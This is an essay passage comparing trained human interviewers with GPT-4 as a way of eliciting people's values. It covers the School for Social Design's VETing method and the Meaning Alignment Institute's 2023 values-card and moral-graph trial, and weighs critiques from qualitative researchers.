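# Replacing human interviewers with chatbots to find out what people value

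## What values cards are, and how chatbots came to write them

A values card is a short record of one thing that a person finds worth living by. It has a title, a brief summary and a list of what the person looks out for when they live that way. Joe Edelman, a philosopher and entrepreneur who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, devised the format and for some years taught people to fill in the cards by interviewing one another. In 2023 his organisation, now the Meaning Alignment Institute, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to interview about 500 Americans and draft their cards. The institute wanted the cards as material for training AI models.

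### Sources of meaning

Edelman begins by distinguishing goals from what he calls "sources of meaning" or "values". In the talk *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning*, he asks his audience what they want to get done, get over with or hand to somebody else, and then what they want to linger on. Goals are things people would speed up or delegate if they could. Sources of meaning are ways of living and paying attention that people would not want to hurry, because they would miss something if they did. His own goal at the time was to publish the video, and he would gladly have delegated the editing. He wanted to linger on the autumn light in Berlin and a meeting with a team he was grateful for.

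He reports that most people can answer both questions but are quicker and more specific about goals. He attributes this to practice, since people write to-do lists but almost never list things to slow down for. This is a teacher's observation, not a measured result, but the rest of the method depends on it. If people lack words for what they find meaningful, asking them directly will reveal little, and someone has to help them find the words.

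Edelman thinks the same lack of words spoils the usual ways of finding out what people want. A company that interviews customers about their needs will mostly hear goals, and counting behaviour does no better. For example, a bar owner may want the place to be good for relaxing with friends. Beer sales are easy to count, but people may drink more when the conversation is dull, and visitor numbers may only reflect a good location. If the owner of a chain used cameras to count smiles per hour, a branch could raise its score by hiring a comedian without bringing customers any closer to their friends.

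Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. Social media companies do a version of this when they add up clicks and viewing hours. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, grants that the practice has strengths: choices are detailed, everyone makes them, and nobody has to be eloquent to make one. But he objects that a choice can come from pressure as easily as from conviction. He imagines Janet, who takes a job at a firm called Soulcrushingjobs.com because she sees no other way to feed her children. Revealed preference would count her choice as a preference for the firm. Edelman thinks that if she was desperate for any job, she actually prefers a better situation, one in which she could choose by her values.

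In the World Values Survey, 60,000 people around the world answer questions such as whether we rely too heavily on science and too little on faith. In *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report from the Meaning Alignment Institute, Edelman and his colleague Oliver Klingefjord object that nobody asks the respondents why, or what ways of living they think science or faith protects. They suspect that people would agree much more in their reasons than in their answers.

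Slogans are the hardest case, because people sincerely offer them as their values. In Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Edelman counts only the ways of living that people have found good for themselves as sources of meaning. He excludes political slogans such as "equality" and norms that people would like everyone to follow. He says "My Body, My Choice" is designed to be contentious, but he finds beneath it the idea that people have their own information about their lives and grow by wrestling with their own decisions, which he does not think is divisive at all.

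Greenberg pressed Edelman on cases that do not fit. Some people regard their own painless death as about the worst thing that could happen, while others would mind it only for the sake of those left behind. This looks like a deep difference in what people value, but Edelman doubted that it was a difference in sources of meaning, because he wants to be able to point to a choice that the person found, or would find, meaningful. Greenberg's own notion of an intrinsic value requires no such choice. The cards therefore cover less than the everyday word "values" does, and any finding that people agree about them applies only to sources of meaning.

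### What goes on a card

To turn "ways of living" into something one can write down, Edelman looks at attention. Suppose he makes a witty remark to his colleagues. An economist would record that he chose the remark over silence or a weaker joke. Edelman thinks an earlier choice reveals more about him. He had decided at some point to look for witty things to say, which is why he had jokes to choose from. He calls a standing decision about what to look for an attentional policy. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines attentional policies more plainly, as the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice.

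Many attentional policies have nothing to do with meaning. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. You check that the place is open and that it suits the intimacy you want. Both criteria shorten the list, but only intimacy is something you would honour for its own sake. They call a policy of attending to something like intimacy constitutive, meaning that the person who follows it considers doing so part of living well.

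Edelman's 2021 draft offers a way to tell the difference, based on whether a person would let someone or something else act for them. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and would happily let a machine do it if it were as safe. Someone who has taken to being honest with friends will also notice benefits, such as closer friendships and unexpected help, but would not send a clone to be honest in their place. They take the benefits as evidence that honesty is part of the kind of friendship they want, and would stay honest if one of the benefits disappeared.

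Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that their distinction between what matters in itself and what is merely useful is "a bit vague". Edelman told Greenberg that it is a spectrum, with having a spouse somewhere in the middle. He explained that people value a whole set of ways of relating, but in practice a life partner is the best way to have them together.

A value, in this vocabulary, is a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together in one kind of situation, and a values card is that set written down. One card that Klingefjord and colleagues print has the title "Epistemic Humility". Its summary is a resolution to qualify what one says according to the strength of the evidence, and to change one's mind readily. Below the summary come four things to attend to:

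- doubts about a claim that stem from the limits of the methods behind it
- the humility that comes with admitting where one's understanding stops
- the clarity gained by keeping facts apart from speculation
- the sense of purpose in revising a belief when evidence turns up against it

They print it beside two others, "Honest Exchange" and "Embodied Authenticity". People with any of the three cards might say they value honesty. But someone with the "Honest Exchange" card watches for ways their words could mislead and for openings to let the other person speak, while someone with "Embodied Authenticity" notices whether their body feels open or tight as they talk. A poll on honesty would count these people as agreeing, even though they would behave quite differently in the same conversation. The best argument for the format is that the cards show this difference.

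"Epistemic Humility" also shows that the format is applied more loosely than it is defined. A person can look out for doubts about a method while deciding what to say, but a sense of purpose in revising a belief is more like a reward for having revised it. Edelman's earlier cards kept the two apart, and in his talk he describes a middle section for what the person attends to and a bottom section for how life goes when they live that way. The bottom section helped distinguish values from goals, since several loose benefits suggested a real value and a single specific motive suggested a goal.

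The definition deliberately excludes some answers. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's launch post for the chatbot project, Edelman and Klingefjord give "white supremacy" as an example of something that is not a value in their sense. When someone gives such an answer, the interviewer is supposed to keep asking until a motive emerges that others can relate to, such as protecting one's community, and the person agrees that this is what they meant.

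### From the School to the chatbot

For some years people did that work. Edelman developed the teaching at the School for Social Design, an online school for people who make products, organisations and events. His *Book introduction* to the school's free textbook, *Values-Based Social Design*, published in September 2021, defines a person's values as what they pay attention to in their most meaningful choices. Students learned to interview others about their sources of meaning, as he explains in *A Movement for Meaning*, the closing part of his talk. A *VET Worksheet* guided the interviewer from a person's story to a draft value and three closing checks. In January 2023 Edelman announced in the school's newsletter that he had condensed much of its teaching into a free talk.

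Edelman had for some time expected machines to take over the interviews. His August 2021 draft lays out what an interviewer could ask, but he says he is not proposing such interviews for collecting data at the scale that economists or recommender systems need. In an appendix, he hopes that hundreds of conversations will teach his group to build automated systems for "assisted introspection" that can "replace these manual interviews". Tens of thousands of automated conversations might then show how to infer people's values from existing data. By the time of the talk, one colleague was using a language model to guess people's sources of meaning, and Edelman had tried several apps that looked for these sources in the games people had played or the people they admired.

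OpenAI funded a trial of this with a large group. Its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), published on 25 May, offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October, about three months after OpenAI expected to pick the winners. OpenAI asked for processes that could run online and scale up, and acknowledged that some of the benefits of meeting in person might be lost. These terms suited a chatbot much better than trained human interviewers. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and Edelman's team won one of the ten grants.

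On 29 August 2023, Edelman and Klingefjord published their plan under the name Democratic Fine-Tuning. The same day, Edelman announced that the group was now called the Institute for Meaning Alignment, which later became the Meaning Alignment Institute. According to the institute's archive, a call for participants went out on 20 September, a report on the first 500 came out on 24 October, and the paper by Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman followed on 29 March 2024. By then the process was called Moral Graph Elicitation. OpenAI funded the work, and Lowe did most of his share while he was a researcher there.

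In the trial, GPT-4 asked people what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. It then looked for the value behind each person's answer and drafted a values card that the person could edit.

Klingefjord and colleagues used the cards to build a moral graph, a network whose points are values cards. Participants also judged whether a person who moved from one value to another had become wiser, and an arrow runs from one card to another where participants broadly agree that the second is wiser in a given context. The graph was intended as an "alignment target", a body of data from which developers can build the objective for training a model. Some developers already train models on short lists of written principles, but Klingefjord and colleagues found such principles too vague to judge a model's behaviour by.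 One principle from an earlier public consultation was that AI should be fun. A card lists things to attend to, which gives a reader or another model something definite to check an answer against. Klingefjord and colleagues left the training itself to later work.

### What changes with the interviewer

The move to GPT-4 changed where the interview started as well as who asked the questions. At the School, interviewers worked from a story in the person's own life. In the trial, people started from what a chatbot should say to a stranger, and discussed their own experience only when the follow-up questions led them to it. Any comparison between the cards people wrote and those GPT-4 wrote has to allow for this difference.

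Having a language model ask the questions and write the card affects how many people can be interviewed, which people, and at what cost. It may also affect whether people answer as thoughtfully as they would with a patient human listener. Before the trial began, Edelman and Klingefjord themselves warned that the chatbot could "lead the witness" and leave people with cards that do not represent their true position. If that can happen, a participant's approval of a finished card may not prove that it represents their values. Edelman has also said that learning to find the values of the people around them changed his students, who came to admire parents, children and friends for things they had not seen in them before. If he is right, a chatbot could write an accurate card and still leave out part of what the interview was for.

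## The case for a human interviewer

The School for Social Design taught its interview as the Values Elicitation Technique, or VETing. Most of the case for keeping people, rather than GPT-4, as interviewers depends on how the interview works.

### From a story to a sentence

The interviewer picks an area of life, often one related to a design project, and asks for a meaningful moment in it, which should have lasted five minutes or an hour, not months or years. The School doesn't explain this limit, but a likely reason is that people can recall what they were noticing during one conversation but not throughout a marriage or a career. The person should also have been doing or appreciating something at the time, so a stroke of luck doesn't count.

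In the team version, several interviewers question one subject, taking turns to lead for about five minutes each. The others listen, and each interviewer copies the subject's words and phrases into three columns on their own worksheet. The context column is for the situation, the attention column for what the subject was looking out for, and the meaning column for what made it feel worthwhile. The *VET Interview Worksheet* suggests questions for each column, such as how to make the context more specific or how the subject wants to "show up" in it. At every step, the interviewer reads back their notes and asks what fits and what to discard.

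The team uses the columns to complete a sentence: when I approach this kind of situation with an eye for this, life gets better in this way. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *New rules for VETing*, a draft for the School's textbook, makes this a game. The first player who can complete the sentence from their notes raises a hand or interrupts, then checks the result with the subject.

To turn a story into a sentence, an interviewer has to decide how general to be. In one of the School's examples, the interviewer asks a woman called Florencia for another time she felt the same way, and she talks about Jessica, her twelve-year-old neighbour. The interviewer might widen the context to Florencia's relationships with young people and ask her whether that is right. The School wants interviewers to keep the subject's own phrase where they can, and to offer it alongside their own version where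 they think it needs changing. It considers a wrong guess useful because the subject's correction brings the interviewer closer to what the subject means.

Many stories turn out to be about something other than a value. To spot a goal, the interviewer can ask whether the person would have been just as happy to get the result by magic, with no effort. If the person mainly wanted other people's approval, the School suggests asking for a different story, one that would have been meaningful even if they had failed or nobody had known. Ideological commitments are harder to get past, and the School tells an interviewer who meets one "you're screwed". A sign of an ideological commitment is that the person thinks everyone else has to live this way too. People tend to offer a real value to others and let them decide whether to adopt it.

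### Testing the value

Once the team has a sentence, someone puts it through three tests with the subject:

- Does the person really attend to this, and when? The interviewer asks for a time when it mattered, a time when something else mattered more, and what the person did before they learned it. The value has to have won out over other ways of approaching the same situation.
- Are the benefits diffuse? The interviewer asks whether the person would still live this way if any single benefit disappeared. A value passes if the person senses many benefits but cannot name them all, or does not keep track of them.
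- Was this the source of meaning in the story? The interviewer asks whether the moment would still have been meaningful if the person's attention had gone elsewhere. The value passes if the answer is no.

If the sentence fails, the interviewer rewords it or drops it. The worksheet ends with a space for a "gift" to the subject, who gives back a final version of the sentence.

Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, another early draft for the textbook, shows why the School asks about benefits through a fuller version of the example about being honest with friends. The narrator feels bad about not having been honest with a friend. When they meet on Monday, the narrator tries to be honest to clear the air. This does more than expected. The friendship feels closer, it is easier to think of what to say, the friend is surprisingly helpful, and the narrator feels more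 like the person they want to be. By Tuesday the narrator has decided, for no single reason, to be honest in all their relationships.

The draft leaves the story there. An interviewer with a worksheet might fill in the columns like this:

| | Context | Attention | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | When I have kept something from this friend | I will tell him | to get it off my chest |
| Tuesday | When I am with people I am close to | I will look out for what I have left unsaid | so we grow closer, talking gets easier and I am more who I want to be |

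Monday's sentence fails the benefits test because the narrator would have no reason to speak up without the relief. Tuesday's sentence passes because the narrator would stay honest even if friends became less helpful. The interviewer would still have to ask when the narrator last wanted to remember this, and whether Monday's meeting would have meant as much if the two had talked about something else. If the answers support it, Tuesday's row is the finished value.

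The worksheet's wording makes this harder than necessary. Its final sentence has the form "When … I will … To …", and the word "to" prompts people to name a single purpose, which the question about benefits is meant to exclude. The team version avoids this problem because it ends with how life changes.

The same draft gives a harder case that also involves honesty. Andrew believes that dishonesty is undermining democracy, so he denounces lies and tries to set an example. He finds this meaningful, and a hasty interviewer would write down honesty as his value. The draft suggests asking him two more questions. Is promoting honesty less meaningful to him when he doesn't feel he is tackling the biggest problem he sees in the world? Does he also find it meaningful to tackle big problems in ways unrelated to honesty, such as reading up on them in a library? If he answers yes to both, he finds meaning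 in tackling big problems, and promoting honesty is just how he currently does it.

This is the best illustration of what a skilled interviewer could add, because a plausible and sincere answer turns out to be wrong. But Andrew and his answers are invented, so the example explains how the questions should work but is not evidence that they work on real people.

The tests also exclude some things that plainly matter. Carla, another invented character, is so used to being vulnerable with her friends that she never thinks about it, so it doesn't count as something she attends to. Brenda is drinking her morning tea when she suddenly sees the bird at her feeder as a fellow explorer of what it is like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful but doesn't know how to repeat it, so she can't make a policy of it. The draft treats both exclusions as acceptable, since Brenda may yet learn to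 live that way and someone else will still have to work at what Carla does without effort. But a strict interviewer would still record no value from an experience that meant a great deal to Brenda.

Nathan Vanderpool, who wrote some of the teaching material, gives some of his own finished values as examples. For him, kindness means helping other people work out how best to care for themselves, and compassion means approaching their faults with his own in mind.

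### Learning to interview

The School for Social Design devoted the first month of its programme to this work. Students met weekly with a personal guide and also had a few group sessions and two or three meetings with mentors. The plan for one student, who was designing rituals around death, included one to three hours of practice a week with other students, teachers and friends. That is roughly four to twelve hours before she started interviewing people who had lost someone.

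The School tells beginners to start with very patient subjects, since it may take an hour to get one good value. With practice, it says, an interviewer can do it in ten minutes, which suits busy people better. These are teachers' estimates, not backed by published timings. They also complicate the case for human interviewers, because much of the argument for a human listener is about patience. An interviewer who gets a story, fills three columns and runs three tests in ten minutes has little time to wait for an answer.

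### What a person can bring

The School's teaching materials do not argue against chatbots, but they contain several reasons to want a person in the role.

One advantage of a team is that several people hear the same answer. Two listeners may put different phrases in the attention column, and the subject can then say which is closer. A lone interviewer, human or not, offers one reading, and the subject may accept it for lack of an alternative. The School does not make full use of this advantage, because its game rewards whoever finishes first and has no step in which the other players object. Another version of the instructions has no team.

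The worksheet keeps the interviewer close to what the subject said. Its columns contain the subject's own phrases, so anyone can compare them with the finished sentence and see which words the interviewer added. A chatbot's transcript could serve the same purpose, so this is a strength of the method more than of the interviewer. A human interviewer adds the habit of reading the notes back during the interview, so the subject can correct them before the sentence is formed.

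A human interviewer and subject can also be quiet together. In the School's instructions, Louise Tiernan suggests that interviewers ask for a minute or two of silence to go over their notes, especially when they are interviewing alone. The pause is meant to help the interviewer, but it also gives the subject time to think.

Tact matters most when an interview touches something painful. The School warns that an emotion that seems too big for the story may come from an earlier trauma. The interviewer should point this out, ask whether the person wants to explore it now, make it easy to stop, and listen without giving advice. This depends on noticing when someone has had enough, which may show in their face or voice before they say so. A chatbot that works through typed messages has only the text to judge from. But the School's students were mostly designers with a few weeks of practice, and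 it is not clear that they should have been exploring trauma.

Interviewers can also draw on their own lives. If a subject says that something was "a kind of authenticity" and gets no further, the School suggests that the interviewer describe their own experience of authenticity and ask whether the subject's is the same. This gives the subject something specific to disagree with. A chatbot could say something similar only by making up the experience.

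### The argument from qualitative research

Qualitative researchers, who use interviews and other non-numerical material to study how people understand their lives, have argued against AI interviewers. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said its AI interviewer had collected answers from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. In response, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argued in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that such a tool can generate qualitative data but cannot carry out qualitative inquiry.

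The first argument for a human interviewer is that a person can adapt to someone's words, tone and demeanour, whereas an AI interviewer can act only within limits set by its designers. This argument is weaker for VETing than for most interviews, because VETing interviewers also work within a designer's limits, with three columns to fill and a sentence to complete. A language model can also choose its follow-up questions based on what someone has just said, though the point about tone and demeanour is harder to answer.

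Their next argument is about positionality, the interviewer's background and relationship to the people they study. Someone who grew up poor may find it easier to talk about debt with an interviewer who did too. Cotter and colleagues think an AI interviewer has no such position, since it has no body or life history, but they don't think it is neutral. It can still reproduce the stereotypes in its training data and the outlook of the company that built it.

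Good researchers also practise reflexivity, which means examining how their own assumptions and position affect what they find. When Cotter and colleagues interview students, for example, they consider how being professors may affect what students are willing to tell them. They publish these reflections so that readers can judge the findings. They believe an AI model is incapable of reflexivity. VETing requires little of it, though. The School warns interviewers against seeing their own values in other people's stories, but the worksheet has no space to record what the interviewer expected to find.

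Finally, they argue that empathy helps an interviewer respect people's boundaries and represent them faithfully. They see a good interview as an effort at mutual understanding rather than an efficient way to extract insights already formed in someone's head. *AI and Interviews*, a conference paper on the same tension, likewise contrasts the savings in time and money with the priority of making meaning with other people. Edelman would agree that people rarely have their values ready to state, but unlike these critics, he hopes a machine can help people find them.

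The best-known statement against generative AI in qualitative research is a 2025 open letter by Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke and two colleagues, with 419 signatures. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, quotes its verdict that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis". As worded, this covers interpreting material that researchers have gathered, not interviewing. But De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, quotes the letter as saying that qualitative research "should remain a distinctly human practice" because generative AI cannot make meaning. If so, the objection should apply to interviewing as well.

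The letter applies more directly to drafting values cards than to asking questions, because drafting a card from a conversation, as GPT-4 did in the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial, is a kind of interpretation. But its argument still does not fit VETing very well, because researchers doing reflexive analysis treat their own viewpoint as an asset in producing meaning, while a values card should contain the subject's viewpoint and as little as possible of the interviewer's.

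Jowsey and colleagues also tested Microsoft's chatbot Copilot on five sets of interviews and focus groups that other researchers had already analysed. De Paoli looks closely at one of the five, for which the original researchers had published 60 quotations, 57 of them word for word. Copilot produced eight, and seven were fabricated. Fabrication on that scale would be a serious problem in a method that relies on people's own words, but De Paoli blames the design, in which Copilot received the whole dataset and every stage of the analysis in a single prompt. The test also dates from September 2024, and a values interview is only one short conversation. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a current model would misquote the person it is talking to.

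Other qualitative researchers reject a ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning-making and bias but does not think they rule out every use. Greenhalgh wants to distinguish AI-led analysis from human-led practices. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, fear that outright rejection would cut their field off from wider developments. Goh, who runs a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, thinks the signatories are protecting a professional identity. He describes a study of classroom discussions in which an AI counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had wrongly dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning.

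GPT-4 interviewed the institute's participants by itself, whereas Greenhalgh's human-led practices and the researchers in Goh's example keep a person in charge. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) likewise concludes that human interviewers should remain central, with AI perhaps suggesting follow-ups or pointing out missed questions. But it reports that AI has matched human interviewers on data quality in surveys and other settings with a fixed protocol. VETing lies between a survey and an open conversation. Its columns and tests make it easier to automate than the interviews these critics have in mind, but the judgement needed to get from Andrew's honesty to what he actually finds meaningful is hard to automate.

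### Where the human case is weak

The School says its interviews "can be intimate", and a sympathetic listener may well hear things that a stranger would not. But people also hide things from listeners whose opinion they care about. *MimiTalk* (2025), a paper on an AI interviewing system, cites research in which anonymous digital interfaces drew more candid answers than human interviewers did, particularly on sensitive topics. VETing students often practised on friends, and people may be especially reluctant to tell a friend something embarrassing. Whether people say more to a person or a machine has to be measured, and Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, have begun to compare the two directly.

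Rapport can also be manipulative. *Paradigm shifts*, a paper on AI's influence on qualitative research, describes an old worry that interviewers fake friendship to get people to talk, then claim the authority to say what they really meant. A VETing interviewer at least has to ask the subject whether the interpretation is right.

Human interviewers also lead their subjects, and the School teaches them to. In one exercise, interviewers learn to steer whatever a person says towards how they want to live. The example is Maxi, who spent a yoga class hoping for a smile from her ex-boyfriend and went home frustrated. Before asking her anything, its author guesses that her blocked value is connection, safety or focus, and leans towards safety or focus because she felt frustrated. The questions that follow are deliberately vague so that she can supply the answer herself, but an interviewer with three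 candidates in mind will find it easy to hear one of them in her answers. The exercise also has interviewers describe their own authenticity and then ask "Is it like that for you too", which is a leading question.

The School's defence is that subjects can say no, and that their corrections improve the result. This works with people who know what they value and don't mind contradicting a friendly interviewer. But VETing exists because people find it hard to put their values into words, and those who need the most help are the least able to notice when a value came from the interviewer. As a safeguard, the School sensibly recommends asking for a second story in which the person lived by the same value. Someone who merely agreed to an attractive sentence should find it harder to think of such a story.

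Nobody appears to have published a test of VETing's reliability, though one would not be difficult to run. Two teams could interview the same people separately, or work from the same recorded stories, and independent judges could check whether they had arrived at the same values. Repeating the interviews a month later would show whether the values last. The School's three tests cannot replace such a study, because they depend on the subject's answers to the interviewer who proposed the value. Until someone runs one, a human interviewer's card is not a reliable standard for judging a chatbot's, and where the two differ, either interviewer could be wrong.

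## The case for a chatbot interviewer

The chatbot's developers compared it with polls and online comment boxes more than with a skilled human interviewer. In its launch post, the Meaning Alignment Institute called for a public process "as lightweight and inclusive as voting" that would also be "as morally thoughtful as courts". Polls are lightweight and inclusive but provide no way to ask people what they mean, so the developers used GPT-4 to ask.

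### The interview, step by step

Each participant first picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. Klingefjord and colleagues chose them to be divisive:

- **Abortion:** A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- **Parenting:** A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old son behave, because he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer.
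- **Weapons:** Someone asks what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol.

The chatbot then asked the participant to help "figure out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like this one" and to say what the response should consider. The Meaning Alignment Institute worded the request this way because it expected people to agree more about what ChatGPT should consider than about what it should reply.

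First answers rarely look like values cards. A participant who picks the parenting question might write that the parent should take the computer away. This rule reveals little about what the participant cares about. GPT-4's instructions listed four ways to find out more.

GPT-4 usually began by asking about similar choices, and what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they are describing. If the participant replied with another rule or slogan, GPT-4 could ask what they attend to when deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is meant to enable. The participant might then say that the boy should learn the satisfaction of finishing something. If this didn't work, GPT-4 could ask for a time when the participant lived by this value or a similar one. If they couldn't think of one, GPT-4 could ask about a person they admire for embodying the value, and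 what that person would pay attention to.

Interviews at the School for Social Design started with a personal story. In the trial, GPT-4 mainly asked for one when people could not answer directly, so a fluent participant could get a values card without describing anything they had done. It sometimes asked sooner, though. In the one complete transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues print, it asks for a personal story in its first follow-up.

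GPT-4 was instructed to keep asking questions until it could confidently write a value in the card format. It had no columns to fill in, so the interview ended when the model assessed that it had enough information. Its instructions also included a check that the attentional policies were constitutive and not merely instrumental, which Klingefjord and colleagues describe as a sanity check. In the homework example, looking for a quiet place for the boy to work would probably fail, because a parent wants the quiet only for the sake of the homework. Looking for moments when he is proud of what he has done might pass. The School's question about whether a person would still live this way without any single benefit checks for the same thing. The chatbot's procedure has no separate step for the School's other two tests, which cover when the person really attends to the value and whether it was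 what made the story meaningful.

A second prompt then turned the policies into a card. One card from the parenting question is titled "Inspiring Discipline", and its summary is an instruction to ChatGPT to inspire and instil discipline. Below that, the card lists four things to attend to: examples of discipline that could inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined actions bring. In a talk about the method, Klingefjord told his audience they could ignore a card's title and description, which the model generates, and look at the policies. But GPT-4 also worded the policies, so their faithfulness to the participant depends on how well it interpreted the chat.

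Finally, the participant could ask for changes until they were satisfied with the card. They then judged which values were wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues omit the text of the interview and card prompts from their paper for brevity and refer readers to the project's open-source repository. OpenAI (2023) also set up a public repository for the code of all ten grant teams, with a folder for this one. The paper explains what GPT-4 had to find out, but not how the prompts told it to phrase its questions. The phrasing matters because a question about the participant's history can be open ("What did you pay attention to?") or leading ("Were you paying attention to his feelings?").

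### Matching new cards with old ones

Participants sometimes saw a different card from the one GPT-4 had just drafted. To build a moral graph, the developers needed many people to vote on the same cards, which could not happen if 500 people each had a differently worded one. They also wanted to identify which group of people held a value, so they had to decide when two people's values were the same.

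The developers therefore kept a pool of "canonical" cards, which was initially empty. When GPT-4 finished a draft, the system searched the pool for similar cards before showing the participant anything. The search used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The developers embedded only the attentional policies, in keeping with Klingefjord's advice to ignore the title and summary. A language model, given another prompt, then judged whether any of the nearby cards expressed the same value as the draft. If one did, the participant saw that card instead, and the chatbot immediately asked how well it represented what they cared about. If none did, the system added the draft to the pool.

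Two cards counted as the same only if they met all four of these criteria:

- A person told to follow one list of policies would pay attention to exactly the same things as a person told to follow the other.
- Someone who had articulated one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- Both cards had roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would see any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

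Two honesty cards from Klingefjord and colleagues show how this should work. "Epistemic Humility" and "Honest Exchange" both include acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge. But someone following "Honest Exchange" would also look for openings to let the other person speak, which "Epistemic Humility" does not mention. The pair therefore fails the first criterion, so the cards stay separate.

These criteria are stricter than the rule in the Meaning Alignment Institute's launch post, which treated two values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. Two people might both advise the girl to talk to her grandmother, one because older people have seen more of life and the other because she should not have to face this alone. Under the earlier rule, they could share a card if they kept making the same choices, but the later criteria should give them separate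 cards because the two people attend to different things.

The second and fourth criteria were harder to apply because the model had to predict how two people would react to each other's cards. The newer participant could object when the older card appeared, but the older participant had no part in the decision at that point. The newer participant also never saw the draft from their own conversation, so they could say whether the older card was good enough but not how it compared with that draft. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the matches after the process, but they don't explain what happened when someone edited a card that other people already shared.

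The arrangement favours the first person to express a value, because their card is drafted from their own conversation, while anyone who matches it later gets a card drafted from a stranger's. This must have happened often, since about 97% of the 500 participants reached a card and the final graph had only 85 values, an average of nearly six people per value.

Matching also shows how common a value is among people with a similar experience, which separate interviews cannot do. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to find 60 chats in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Those chats led to 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the chats (22%). Without matching, the developers would have had 60 differently worded cards and no count of how many expressed the same value.

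### What the developers claim for it

The developers' first claim is that people begin with slogans but can get past them with the right questions. Klingefjord and colleagues think that people can hold the same political position without sharing the same values. One person may oppose hierarchies in organisations because they want to hear from people without power, and another because they think large hierarchies are inefficient. A third may oppose them because of peer pressure, or because they like sharing a cause with others.

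The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of a participant who thinks ChatGPT should tell the girl to talk to a local religious leader. The participant's reason may be that she should have wise mentors, and people who would never send her to a priest might agree with that. One policy that participants in the trial arrived at was to help a person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience.

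As evidence, Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants reached a card, including some who started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, from 1 to 5. The model based its rating on whether the message echoed political talking points and ignored the specifics of the question, passed strong judgement on how other people live, or tried to persuade the reader.

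The 97% figure shows only that GPT-4 could almost always produce a card. A system built to write a card is likely to write one whether or not the person has a value of that kind. The Meaning Alignment Institute admits in a footnote that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and that the chatbot then "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". An interviewer trained at the School could drop the sentence or ask for another story. A higher failure rate might have meant that the chatbot was rejecting answers that did not fit.

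The next argument is that a chatbot is more consistent. The chatbot followed the same instructions with every participant, whereas interviewers at the School decided for themselves how general to make a value. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, putting every chat through the same process gives the cards roughly the same level of detail. Otherwise, participants comparing two values might mistake the broader one for the wiser one. Klingefjord and colleagues add that developers can adjust how specific the cards are. Developers would only have to change a prompt, while a school would have to retrain its interviewers.

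However, the same instructions do not produce the same interview every time. GPT-4 wrote its questions during each interview, and the pool of existing cards was empty for the first participant and nearly complete for the last. A flaw in the prompt also affects every participant, whereas human interviewers' different habits may partly cancel out over hundreds of interviews. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the chatbot double-checks that it has not planted a value in someone's mind.

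A chatbot also leaves a complete record of each interview. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that anyone can trace a winning value back to what individual participants typed. They contrast this with the usual training on human feedback, in which paid workers choose between a model's answers and leave no record of the values behind their choices. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that an outside group could audit how chats are turned into cards, which would make it harder for an AI company to slip in a value that suits its business.

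The developers' best argument is that a chatbot interview leaves a transcript that others can check. This argument doesn't depend on GPT-4 being a good interviewer, because the transcript contains the evidence if the model misreads someone. A recording of a human interview would do the same, but the School's worksheets are only notes. Matching complicates the check. If a participant received someone else's card, an auditor would need the participant's own chat, the draft they never saw, the chat behind the older card, and some explanation of why the model matched the two. The institute says such an audit is possible but does not report one.

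Finally, the developers argue that values drawn from people's own past choices are hard to fake. Klingefjord and colleagues reason that people learn what to attend to only by living by a value regularly. A rousing speech can get a crowd to say it values justice, but it does not teach anyone what a just person notices when sharing out work. The Meaning Alignment Institute likewise expects that a marketing slogan would rarely reach the graph, because the chatbot keeps asking what people care about underneath it. Klingefjord and colleagues limit this claim to well-meaning people who repeat what they have picked up, and leave deliberate manipulation to later work. Someone who set out to cheat could ask another language model for a convincing list of values.

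Even for honest participants, the argument works only if the list comes from them. GPT-4 may turn someone's two vague answers into four specific policies, even if no one has lived by them. The question about role models adds to this problem, because people can describe what a grandmother or a favourite teacher would notice without ever having noticed it themselves. The argument is stronger for the School's interview than for the chatbot's, because the School starts with something the person did.

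### More than the interviewer changed

The opening question was not the only thing that changed along with the interviewer.

| | School for Social Design | 2023 trial |
|---|---|---|
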